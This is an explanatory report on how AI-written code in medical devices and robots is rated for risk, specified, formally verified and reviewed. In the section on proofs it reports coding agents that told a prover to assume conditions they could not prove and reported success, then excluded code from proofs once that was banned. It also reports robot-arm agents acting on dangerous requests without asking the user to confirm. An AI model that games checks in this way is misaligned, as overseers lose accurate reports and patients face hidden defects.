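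Real hardware also depends on the software underneath. *SimEX* (2026) notes that robot code a model generates in one pass, without trying it on the robot, often relies on ready-made functions for seeing objects, planning movements and gripping. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had AI models write an entire drone control station, which let a person send the drone somewhere by clicking on a map, in about two weeks of human time. Burke pasted error messages back to the model without reading the code, tested each version on the bench and eventually flew a real drone with it.

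However, existing firmware kept the drone level and drove its motors. A medical robot could use the same arrangement, with AI-written code running on top of well-tested motion control. The motion control can limit speed and keep the machine stable, but it cannot detect a wrong destination, so it will move an instrument smoothly to the wrong place.

Developers can also let an agent write code while the robot works, instead of giving the robot a finished program. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this with three OpenAI models, which saw a scene through a camera and wrote the code to move an arm. In 17 of the 36 simulated tasks, the user made an innocent request that was dangerous in that scene, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth was wet. Depending on the model and its settings, the agent reached an unsafe state in 12 to 17 of these tasks. It never refused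 or asked the user to confirm.

GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 12 of the 17 tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 16 at its highest. Sun and Zhang attribute the increase to ability, since a more capable agent is more likely to finish whatever it starts. They also ran five tasks once each on a real arm to check that the simulator wasn't causing the unsafe behaviour. The tasks were designed to contain a danger, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But the mistake resembles those in AI-written code in general, where a missing requirement was the most common single cause of errors. Here the missing requirement came from the robot's surroundings, which the agent could observe through a camera.

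The code that Sun and Zhang's agents wrote went straight to the arm, with no time for anyone to review it. A hospital that used such an agent to fetch supplies or handle samples could not approve the code in advance, so it would have to limit what the arm could do.

Regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for. The FDA's 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots covers system stability, delays, control of instrument motion and software, as Kelly reports. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, include finalizing the draft quickly, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and to address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility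 in robotic surgery device guidance*.

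## Rating the risk and deciding how strict the process must be

An insulin app, a surgical robot and a program that counts radioactive seeds need different amounts of checking, and two international standards help a manufacturer decide how much. ISO 14971 sets out how to find and reduce a medical device's risks, and IEC 62304 uses the result to determine how strictly the manufacturer must develop the software. Expert committees wrote both standards, so they are evidence of what regulators and auditors expect, but not of how many injuries the rules prevent. The worked examples below use invented figures.

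### Risk management step by step

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump that gives morphine after surgery, and a coding agent wrote some of the firmware that drives the pump's motor. The company works through the steps of ISO 14971 and keeps the results in a risk management file.

| Step | What the company records for the pump |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Morphine, which slows breathing |
| Sequence of events | The firmware misreads the rate after a battery change, the motor runs ten times too fast, and no nurse notices |
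| Hazardous situation | A patient receives ten times the intended dose |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing |
| Severity | Death |
| Probability | How often the sequence happens, multiplied by how often it ends in harm |
| Control | A separate valve that closes when the flow passes a limit |
| Remaining risk | The valve sticks, or its limit is too high for a small child |

The morphine is always a hazard, but it can hurt a patient only when a sequence of events exposes them to too much of it. That sequence can be indirect. In the American edition of IEC 62304, AAMI (2016) gives the example of software that leads to the wrong treatment by providing misleading information. An image viewer would do this if it made a possible cancer look like a harmless cyst. IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical-device regulators, gives examples of software hazards that a company can compare with its own list.

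Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a mechanical fault, the company can estimate the probability from past failures. If a worn gear makes the pump run too fast in 1 of 100,000 infusions, and 1 in 20 of those patients dies before a nurse steps in, the probability of death is 1 in 2 million per infusion. If the company set a limit of 1 in a million in advance, it accepts the risk because the probability is below that limit.

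When a risk is too high, the company considers controls in a fixed order. It first tries to make the design itself safer, for example with a syringe too small to hold a fatal dose. Protective devices such as the valve come next, and warnings and training come last because they depend on people. The company must then verify that each control works and creates no new hazard, since a valve that closes too readily would leave patients in pain. It keeps the file open after release because complaints and repairs may reveal a sequence of events that nobody thought of.

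### The three software safety classes

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer gives each software system a class according to the worst harm it could contribute to. Under the standard's amendment (IEC, 2015), which is still in force, the manufacturer counts only the risk that remains after any controls outside the software.

| Class | Remaining risk | What the manufacturer must do, in addition to the classes above |
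|---|---|---|
| A | None, or acceptable | Test the finished software against every requirement, record the results, and list known defects before release |
| B | Unacceptable, but the injury would not be serious | Divide the software into units, verify them, test them together, and look for the kinds of defect that the programming technology tends to introduce |
| C | Unacceptable, with possible death or serious injury | Write a detailed design for every unit and its connections, and identify the parts that must stay separate from each other |

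A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A manufacturer can also rate parts of a program separately. When it handles several parts as a group, the strictest class in the group applies to all of them unless the manufacturer records a reason for a lower one.

The class C design would be especially useful for AI-written code because Tufano and colleagues found that mistakes often start with a missing requirement. For the laboratory function that compared dates as text, a design of each connection would have had to state the date format, and the developer could have given that format to the model. Class A does not require anyone to document the format.

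The class can be no more reliable than the hazard analysis behind it. For example, a team might have rated the t:connect app low-risk if nobody had foreseen that it could drain the pump's battery.

### Why a low error rate does not lower the class

When a manufacturer sets the class, the standard requires it to assume that the software will fail: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical-device makers, points out that this assumption applies only to setting the class, which manufacturers tend to overlook.

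The reason is that the company cannot measure the probability in advance. It knows how often gears wear out from pumps it has already sold, but nobody can say how often an undiscovered defect will cause a failure. For the pump's firmware, the company therefore replaces the gear's 1 in 100,000 with 1 and keeps the other figure:

1 × 1/20 = 1 death in 20 infusions

This is far above the limit of 1 in a million, so the firmware is in class C. The calculation does not include the code author's error rate, so the firmware would still be in class C if a newer model cut the 3.8% that Leith measured for Claude to 0.01%.

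The class is the same whether the code's author is careful or careless. Manufacturers could fairly object to this, but the class determines how much evidence they have to gather, and without that evidence nobody would know which kind of author they had. A lower error rate still helps patients, because fewer defects remain to be found.

The valve does appear in the calculation. If it fails to close on 1 in 100,000 of the occasions when it is needed, the result is:

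1 × 1/20 × 1/100,000 = 1 death in 2 million infusions

The risk is now acceptable, and the firmware drops from class C to class A. With a cheaper valve that fails 1 time in 10,000, the result is 1 in 200,000, and the firmware stays in class C. The small syringe instead limits the harm. If it held only enough morphine to make a patient drowsy, the firmware would be in class B at worst.

So a manufacturer can reduce its paperwork by installing a better valve, but not by using a better AI model. The control has to be outside the software. Insulet's confirmation screen was part of the same app as the faulty dose field, so it would not count. Before 2015, only hardware could lower the class, according to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools. The 2015 amendment also accepts an independent software system or a health-care procedure, such as a second nurse checking the rate, although it is harder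 to estimate how often a busy nurse will miss an error than how often a valve will stick.

### The second edition

Manufacturers must keep using the three classes in the current edition of IEC 62304, because the second edition is still a draft and they cannot claim to conform to it. The standard first appeared in 2006, and a full revision has been under way for years. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* wrongly announced publication for 12 August 2026. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee had worked through nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was about to issue another. The institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, the project record at Serbia's standards institute, also shows a committee draft, and an October update to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) confirms the draft status.

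The draft replaces the classes with two levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C together, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The German committee is discussing whether manufacturers could bring back something like B and C within Level II, so the simplification may not last.

A proposed criterion for Level I could have a larger effect. According to IntuitionLabs, software would qualify only if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. The pump's firmware would then stay at Level II no matter how good the valve was, so manufacturers would have less reason to build one. The Johner Institute describes an earlier draft that still counted controls outside the software, so it is unclear whether such controls will count.

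The draft also covers all health software, including hospital information systems, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304*. According to Qualio's summary, the design document for the revision drops the binding reference to ISO 14971, so manufacturers would no longer have to follow that standard specifically. IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 draft includes a guidance-only annex on AI-enabled software.

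None of this deals directly with code written by a language model. The annex is about devices that contain AI. The draft excludes the validation of software tools used to design devices, and a coding agent would probably count as one of those tools. Similarly, DIN's *ISO/TS 24971-2* (2026), a new guide to applying ISO 14971, concerns machine learning.

One clarification does affect AI-written code. Christian Kaestner, who is helping to draft the edition, explains in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that manufacturers must control whatever they need to recreate the software, such as the source code or the compiler. A compiler turns the same source code into the same program each time, but a language model may answer the same prompt with different code, and its vendor may withdraw the model. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on the prompt to reproduce the code and has to keep the code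 itself.

### Is AI-written code SOUP?

A company might hope to treat AI-written code as SOUP, software of unknown provenance, since nobody can fully explain how the model produced it. Under the definition in AAMI's edition, SOUP is either a component that is already developed, generally available and not made for the medical device, or a previously developed component without adequate records of its development.

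Code that an agent writes for a pump fits neither description, because it is new and made for the device. The manufacturer therefore has to carry out every task required for the code's class, as it would for an employee's code. This is an interpretation of the definition and not an official ruling, since the standard does not mention language models.

Older AI-written code is harder to classify. If a cardiologist built a prototype by prompting an AI last year and kept no records, part of it could meet the second description of SOUP. But a note to the definition bars a manufacturer from calling its whole product SOUP. The manufacturer could use the old part only as one component among others, and would have to specify what that part must do and assess the risk if it fails.

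An open-source library remains SOUP even if its volunteers now use a coding agent. For SOUP in classes B and C, the manufacturer also has to review the defects the supplier has published. A popular library has thousands of users who find and report defects, but a function that a model has just written has no users yet. Labelling that function SOUP would therefore remove its development records without providing evidence from other users to replace them.

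### Which coding rules apply

Umer tested chatbots using MISRA's coding rules for critical systems. The best-known set, MISRA C, covers C, the language in which much device firmware is written. MISRA has long been more lenient with some machine-generated code, and a manufacturer might expect AI-written code to qualify for the same treatment.

The leniency is for a different kind of tool, an automatic code generator that translates an engineer's diagram of a control system, drawn in a modelling program, into C. MISRA (2025), in an introduction to its guidelines for such tools, compares the process to compilation. Some coding rules protect human readers, such as the rule against names that differ only by a letter l and a digit 1. Code that no person reads or edits doesn't need these rules, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*. Projects use a re-categorization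 plan, which MISRA (2020) describes in its compliance document, to record which rules they relax.

MISRA's introduction does not mention language models. According to Parasoft, which sells tools for checking code against MISRA's rules, MISRA took an explicit position with MISRA C:2025 that developers should treat code from a language model as handwritten, because it lacks the deterministic guarantees of a model-based generator. DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* adds that MISRA does not recommend the re-categorization for such code. Both accounts come from Parasoft, which benefits if more code needs checking, but they agree with how MISRA's introduction defines a generator.

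Determinism is only part of the difference, since a developer can set some language models to give the same answer every time, and that answer may still be wrong. The larger difference is that the diagram has an exact meaning and can run as a simulation. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers give the diagram and the generated code the same inputs and compare the results. Nobody can run an English prompt, so engineers have nothing to compare the AI-written code with until someone writes a specification.

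Coding rules that help people read code still serve a purpose when AI writes it, because reading is one of the few ways to find a wrong assumption in such code. A firm that drops the rules because no person reads its code is also going without that check. Following the rules need not be a great burden. The preprint *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks and reports the reduction in its title.

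### How many people a defect harms before anyone notices

Neither the class nor the coding rules depend on how many people use the software. A viewer used in one clinic gets the same class as one used in a thousand hospitals, although a defect in the second can hurt far more people before the manufacturer finds out.

Suppose hospitals use a viewer for 100,000 scans a day, and a new version has a defect that harms 1 patient in every 1,000 scans. It then harms 100 people a day. Most of these injuries look like ordinary illness or a doctor's mistake, so suppose that staff report only 1 in 20 to the manufacturer, which acts after three reports. The average number of people harmed by then is:

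3 reports ÷ 1/20 = 60 people

This calculation does not include the number of scans per day. A smaller release takes longer to reach the third report but harms the same number of people before then. It helps afterwards, while the manufacturer investigates and gets hospitals to stop using the version. Suppose that takes 10 days.

| | Full release | Pilot in 1% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
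| People harmed per day | 100 | 1 |
| Average time to the third report | About 14 hours | About 60 days |
| People harmed by then | 60 | 60 |
| People harmed during the 10-day response | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,060 | 70 |

The pilot prevents about 990 injuries only if it lasts long enough. If the company ran it for two weeks, about 14 people would be harmed, and there would be only a 3% chance that staff had reported three of them. The company would probably see no reason to stop and would release the version everywhere, harming about 1,000 more people. Coding agents make short pilots tempting because the next version may be ready within days.

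The number harmed before the third report could also be far from the average. With these figures, it would be between about 20 and 105 in four cases out of five. The share of injuries that staff report has an even larger effect. If they reported 1 in 200, as might happen when a viewer makes a cancer look like a cyst, the average would be 600. The pilot would then need about 600 days to reveal the defect, so a manufacturer could not rely on injury reports and would have to look for wrong measurements directly, for example by comparing the viewer's results with those from other software.

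The 10-day response may be optimistic too, since Tandem's first repair of t:connect was incomplete and the next version took months.

### Letting a language model draft the risk file

Risk files are long, and the manufacturer has to update them whenever the software changes. If coding agents make changes more frequent, companies will want help with the files too. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on using language models for safety engineering. The largest group, 29 papers, concerned failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Only a few papers dealt directly with medical devices.

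In the studies, models quickly produced useful lists of candidate hazards, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, wrote entries too general to use, and proposed weak controls. For the morphine pump, a model would probably list a wrong dose and a blocked tube. It could miss the battery change in the example, because that hazard depends on how this pump's firmware stores the rate.

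Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that the model work from the company's own documents and cite a source for every statement. Each item in the file would include an identifier, its supporting evidence, its assumptions and a record of who reviewed it. A second step would check for weak support and contradictions, and an expert would then accept or reject the item and record why. The system would not decide whether the device is safe.

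They want the sources partly because a model can write a convincing statement that the company's documents don't support. If a draft puts the valve's failure rate at 1 in 100,000 and links to a test report, an engineer can check the figure. Without the link, the engineer has to repeat the work or trust the model. A wrong figure can change the firmware's class, since in the calculation above a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have kept it in class C. If the company later buys a different valve, the links also let it find every statement that relied on the old report.

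The proposal is reasonable, but the paper only outlines how to test it. The test would use unpublished or newly built cases, because a model may have seen the public examples in training, and would compare the model's output with experts' own analyses. Measures would include missed hazards, unsupported claims and review time.

Source links can show that a statement has support, but they can't reveal a hazard that the draft leaves out. The t:connect app's crashes affected the pump's battery because of how the phone restarts apps, which the company's own documents might never have described. The risk of missing a hazard is greater if the same model also wrote the code, since it may overlook the same condition in both. In some of the reviewed papers, a model instead looks for doubts about a safety argument that people wrote. That seems a safer first use, because a false doubt takes up some of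 an engineer's time, while a missed hazard can affect every patient who uses the device.

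## Writing the specification and proving code against it

A risk file may record that a doctor could act on an out-of-date laboratory result. The manufacturer then writes a requirement, such as "the screen must show the patient's most recent result". A computer can't check code against that sentence until someone decides exactly what it means. The most recent result could mean the one from the last sample taken or the last one the laboratory reported, and a patient may have no results at all. A specification defines what the program must do in each case. Testers can compare the program's output with the specification. Formal verification can also show, through a machine-checked mathematical proof, that the code meets the specification for every permitted input.

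Only one of the studies below concerns medical data, and it is a proof of concept. The others used general software, such as programming exercises, security code and an operating system.

### From requirement to theorem

The `latest_result` function, which compared dates as text, could have this specification:

```
Permitted input:  any list that contains at least one result
Required output:  (a) the output is one of the results in the list
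                  (b) no result in the list comes from a later sample
```

The theorem is that the function's output satisfies (a) and (b) for every permitted input. A correct function goes through the list and remembers the latest result so far. The proof shows that the remembered result is correct after the first entry and stays correct after each additional entry, so it is correct at the end, however long the list is.

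Nobody could prove this theorem about the faulty function, because it ranks 28 November above 3 December. But if a model writes the specification too, its version of (b) may also compare dates as text. The proof then succeeds, and the doctor still sees the old potassium value. If the model leaves out (b), a function that always returns the first result in the list passes.

Several kinds of software can check such proofs. With Lean or Rocq, a person or a language model writes the proof and a small program checks every step. Dafny, Verus and SPARK leave most of the proving to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that proof checking suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invented step and the model has to try again.

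### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers combinations that a tester might never try. InteleShare showed wrong lengths only after a user rotated a reconstructed view by hand, and a proof that its ruler measures correctly would have to hold for every rotation.

However, a proof covers only what someone specified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and proved with SPARK, which checked 49,280 separate conditions. In one program, an agent swapped two fields when calculating an encryption key. The code still passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent program.

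Agents can also get a proof to succeed by reducing what it checks. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some conditions, it set the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded sections of code from the proof instead. Banning all exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, is legitimately left out of the proof. A person therefore has to check what an agent excluded.

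A program can be "verified" without proof that its output is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 follow another team's published method to write Dafny programs for 164 simple tasks, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those set no requirement for the output, so Dafny had mainly confirmed that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a requirement that referred to a separately stated specification. That figure undercounts useful proofs, because some of the others had a meaningful requirement written into the program itself.

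The same researchers built a system that requires this link. On two sets of Rust programming tasks, 11% and 15% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faulty specifications could explain many of these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in translating the programs.

A system that contains proved code can still fail in the parts that have no proofs. By February 2026, AI agents had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude then tested the converted library with more than 105 million malformed inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in the runtime, the software that every Lean program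 relies on. Verified code in a medical device or robot can likewise fail because of defects in the compiler, operating system or hardware.

Most proofs also don't cover speed. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system of AI agents produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks. When the researchers ran those programs, 44 took too long, 2 used too much memory and only 6 passed. Similarly, a surgical robot's program could be proven to calculate every position correctly and still stall for 20 milliseconds, making the arm overshoot.

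### A verified program for a pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Healthy people usually have a saturation of 95% or more. In *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, Samplawski and Cobb (2026) had language models write a program that converts an oximeter's readings to FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. Both work at SRI International, a research institute, and their project aims to equip a mobile care vehicle where staff could add new devices without a software developer.

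The system starts with two schemas, one for the oximeter's data and one for the FHIR record. Each schema lists the fields a record must contain and the values each field may take. A language model writes a conversion program in the language of PVS, a theorem prover. PVS tries to prove that the program's output always fits the FHIR schema, and the program scores 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system shows earlier programs and their scores to a model, which edits or rewrites them. Once PVS accepts a program, another tool translates it into C by fixed rules.

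The researchers ran the process 10 times, with 20 rounds in each run, using four OpenAI models that ranged from GPT-5 down to the small GPT-5 nano. PVS accepted 37.4% of the programs on average, but the rate varied widely between runs. The first success took about 10 minutes and cost $0.18 on average, and a complete run took 43 minutes and cost $0.87. Every run produced an accepted program, and all ten were essentially the same. The models had little knowledge of the PVS language, so the researchers put a reference guide and an example in the prompt. Newer models would probably succeed more often.

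The paper prints one of the accepted programs under the heading "Verified Correct PVS Theory". Comparing it with the printed schemas shows what the proof covers:

| Field from the oximeter | Values the input schema allows | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 88 to 100, or 127 | Copies it into the record |
| Pulse rate | 59 to 82, or 255 | Ignores it |
| Pulse waveform | 0 to 99 | Ignores it |
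| Valid reading | 0 or 1 | Ignores it |
| Finger present | 0 or 1 | Ignores it |

The program files every reading under "Patient/example" and dates it 1 January 1970. If the vehicle carried two patients, their readings would go into one record, and nobody could tell from the dates which reading was newest.

The program records the code 127 as a saturation of 127%. The paper does not explain the code, but it almost certainly means there is no reading, since saturation can't exceed 100%. A nurse would know that 127% is impossible, but other software might accept it. For example, three readings of 88% and one of 127% average almost 98%, which looks healthy.

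Ignoring the flags is more dangerous because it can produce believable errors. If the sensor slips off and the oximeter sends its last reading of 97 with both flags set to 0, the record shows a normal saturation.

The proof also excludes the patients who most need attention. PVS proved the theorem only for readings that fit the input schema, which rules out a saturation of 80% or a pulse of 110. The schema's narrow ranges appear to come from a small sample of recorded data. The printed program would copy an 80 correctly, since it copies whatever it receives, but the proof does not guarantee this. Other software that used the same schema to filter incoming data would discard the reading.

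A useless program could also easily satisfy the theorem. The output schema accepts any number as the saturation and any text as the patient and time, so a program that reported 98% for everyone would pass. Samplawski and Cobb attribute the agreement between their ten runs to strict verification, which they think allows essentially one valid conversion. But the schemas allow many conversions, and the models probably agreed because copying the saturation is the obvious thing to do.

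A program that handled a missing finger correctly would fail the proof, because the study's schema requires a value in every record. FHIR has a field for explaining why a value is missing, but a record may use that field only if it contains no value, according to FHIR's *Resource Observation*, the working draft of the standard's next version. The schema also omits the status field, which marks a result as, for example, preliminary, final or entered in error. The draft makes that field mandatory, as does *International Patient Access*, a published guide from HL7, the organization behind FHIR.

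The proof does guarantee output in the target schema, as Samplawski and Cobb say, but the heading over their program suggests a stronger claim. The oximeter's data contain no patient or time, so no program could have filled in those fields correctly from this input. Samplawski and Cobb call the work a first step and do not report using it on patients, but it shows that models can write provable code for a health-data task in minutes, for less than a dollar.

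### A specification that rejects these faults

To fix the program, someone first has to fix the specification. Here is a version in plain logic, in which the vehicle's network supplies the patient and the time along with each reading:

```
A reading r is usable if
    r.valid = 1  and  r.finger_present = 1  and  0 <= r.saturation <= 100

For every reading r that the oximeter can send,
every patient p and every time t,
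the record that the program produces must satisfy all of these:

1.  record.patient = p
2.  record.time = t
3.  if r is usable:      record.value = r.saturation, in percent
4.  if r is not usable:  record has no value, and has a reason for its absence
5.  record meets FHIR's full definition, including a status
```

A prover could not accept the printed program against this specification. Each of the following faults breaks at least one line:

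| Fault | Line that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Files the reading under "Patient/example" | 1 |
| Dates the reading 1 January 1970 | 2 |
| Reports 98% for everyone | 3 |
| Changes or drops a reading of 80% | 3 |
| Records the code 127 as 127% | 4 |
| Records a saturation when no finger is present | 4 |
| Leaves out the status | 5 |

Writing line 1 would have exposed the missing patient before any model wrote code, because the oximeter's schema contains nothing that could go there. So a specification can be useful even if nobody proves the code against it.

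The new version still omits the pulse rate, which needs its own record. Also, if staff move the oximeter to another patient and the network still supplies the old name, the program will file the reading under the wrong person while meeting every line of the specification.

The range that counts as "usable" is also a clinical decision. Some devices send 0 when they have no reading, so the range may need to start above 0. Manufacturers usually test accuracy only down to about 70%, but a range that started there would treat a reading of 65% as missing. Recording the number with a warning would be safer. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, notes that a specification for a medical device encodes values as well as logic. Writing the range down at least lets other people see the choice and object to it.

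A developer can test a specification by checking whether it rejects programs that are known to be wrong. A program that always reports 98% takes a minute to write, and it would have shown that the SRI theorem was too weak. Vempaty and colleagues ran a similar check on the specifications of 1,316 programs that had both a proof and a clean run on hidden tests. They checked whether each specification accepted right answers, rejected wrong ones, and permitted the right inputs. Only 535 programs, or 41%, had specifications that passed. The others had been proved against inadequate specifications.

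### Properties that resist specification

Some requirements for an image viewer are easy to specify, such as calculating density from the header, keeping left and right in place and measuring in millimetres. It is much harder to specify that a radiologist can read the image. A specification could require visibly different greys for tissues that differ by 24 Hounsfield units, which is about 15 greys on a display that spreads 400 units over 256 greys. But whether a radiologist notices a faint mass also depends on its size, the noise in the scan, the monitor, the light in the room and how tired the radiologist is. The manufacturer has to test this by asking radiologists to read scans with known findings.

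Philipp came to the same conclusion about a messaging program with proved components. No proof could show that its display was smooth or looked acceptable, so people had to judge that. He recommends turning such properties into automatic checks where possible. For example, the time an encryption routine takes can reveal a secret key, and a proof that its results are correct can't rule this out. Philipp therefore added timing measurements that each new version had to pass. A robot's developer could do the same with the longest delay in the control loop.

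It is also easier to specify what a device must never do than what it must eventually do. "The pump never delivers more than two units in an hour" is a clear rule, but a pump that never delivers any insulin satisfies it, and the patient could develop ketoacidosis. The specification therefore also needs a deadline for delivering each dose, and a proof that the pump meets it would rest on assumptions about the battery and motor.

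The same limitation affects one of the largest recent proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system from MIT. Their main theorem limits what may appear on the screen after a user types certain commands, but a system that displayed nothing would also satisfy it. They ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also does not cover privacy between programs, so one program might still be able to learn another's data, which would concern a hospital.

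### How well models now write proofs

Proving code against its specification used to be too much work for almost all medical software. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code. By 2009, its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

The verified part of xv6 is a similar size, at 6,657 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished its proof in 102 days, including the time to build their method, and the proof is about 1.6 million lines long. It covers the machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it. The two researchers still did much of the thinking. They set the overall plan, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts that totaled about three times the length of their paper.

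Philipp reports a similar but smaller change. A junior developer took about six weeks to write one encryption scheme and prove it free of runtime errors such as overflows. With an agent, a comparable job took about six hours of supervision. This is a single comparison, and neither proof showed that the code computed the right answer.

Models have improved quickly on DafnyBench, which tests whether a model can restore the missing hints in a program so that Dafny accepts it. The best score in the original study was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later test in which the strongest single model scored about 89% and the models together solved about 96% of the programs.

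VeriContest, a set of about 1,000 competition problems in Rust, appeared in May 2026. Its creators gave models the specification and the code and asked for a proof. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 13.95% of problems with one attempt each. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems arising from the problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

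The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus could check and revise each proof up to 40 times and used Lean instead of Verus. The researchers also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The researchers' company, Asymptotic, verifies software for customers, so it benefits if the method looks strong, but Lean checked every proof in the main run.

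These results make it realistic to prove parts of a device's software correct, such as a unit conversion or a dose limit. A later section describes a small verified core for insulin dosing. But people had already written the specifications for VeriContest, and competition problems state precisely what a program must do, which hospital requirements rarely do.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

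In the original VeriContest results, which give separate scores for each stage, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 92% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48%. The October results removed the difficulty with proofs, but Serbanuta and colleagues did not try to write specifications from the plain-language descriptions. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a set of tasks for testing whether agents can do this, is based on the view that writing specifications is becoming the bottleneck.

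The best evidence for that view is *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problem reports from public software projects. The model fixed 85.0% of them without help, judged by hidden tests. When the model first wrote its own formal specification and proved its code against it, the rate was about the same, at 83.8% to 85.6% depending on the prover. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to an average of 95.1%. About three points of that gain came from learning which parts of the program to change.

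Only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote passed an audit by other AI models. Most of the rest failed because they left out functions that the repair needed, although what they did describe was usually correct. A specification of Tandem's t:connect app would have this fault if it described every number on the screen but left out the Bluetooth traffic that drained the pump's battery.

Models may struggle to write specifications because they get so little feedback. A prover rejects a wrong proof and often shows where it failed, so the model can try again. But if the specification omits a requirement, the proof can still succeed, and the model gets no sign that anything is missing. Philipp concludes that agents can achieve only what they get feedback on. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, adds that specifying goals was already among the hardest parts of software engineering,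 and that writing prompts is a form of specification.

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to specifications but still considers this progress, since a specification is far quicker to write than a proof by hand. It can also be much shorter than the code, as with the five lines for the oximeter, which makes it easier for a clinician to review. But the clinician still has to notice what is missing, and a short specification does not help much with that.

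As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a simple program as the specification. A developer and a model write a slow version that is obviously correct, the model writes a fast one, and a prover checks that the two always give the same output. For an image viewer, the slow program could calculate each distance from the header's position fields, and the fast version for tablets would have to match it. The proof would have caught the error in the tablet viewer that halved the size of a kidney mass. It would not catch an error that both programs share, such as subtracting 1024 from every CT value.

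Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that developers can choose how much to specify based on how reliable the software has to be. A light specification can be a few tests that settle the most likely misunderstandings. A clinic's appointment tool might need only these tests, while an insulin pump's dose limit would justify a full specification and proof.

Philipp would like standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications, so that developers don't have to translate a standard from prose. FHIR already publishes such schemas, and using the complete schema would have exposed the missing status field in the SRI study. But a schema mostly describes the form of a record, so a reading filed under the wrong patient's name would still pass.

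He also suggests having several agents work separately from the same standard and comparing their results, which should expose mistakes that only one agent makes. But agents with similar training may share an assumption, such as the usual intercept for a CT scanner, and would then agree on the wrong answer.

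## Reviewing and testing code that a model wrote

Manufacturers rarely prove that more than a small part of their code is correct. For the rest, they rely on review, in which someone reads a change before it is added to the product, and on tests, which run the program and compare its results with the right answers. The evidence below comes from general software, a car-parts supplier, a group of students and the office system of one healthcare practice. No comparable measurements from a marketed medical device appear to exist.

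### When code outgrows its readers

Reading code can catch mistakes that tests miss. A reviewer who knows CT scanners would question a line that subtracts 1024 from every pixel, even if the tests pass because every test scan came from a scanner for which 1024 is right. But reading code is slow. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, 15,000 lines take 50 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer could read in a week.

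*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 the firm's technical chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. After ten months the firm had come close to its target, and its own labels attributed about 90% of changes to AI. Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many changes as before. Within months of the order, automated review covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

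The firm did not undo or fix a larger share of its changes afterwards, but this suggests only that lighter review let through few extra failures that people noticed.

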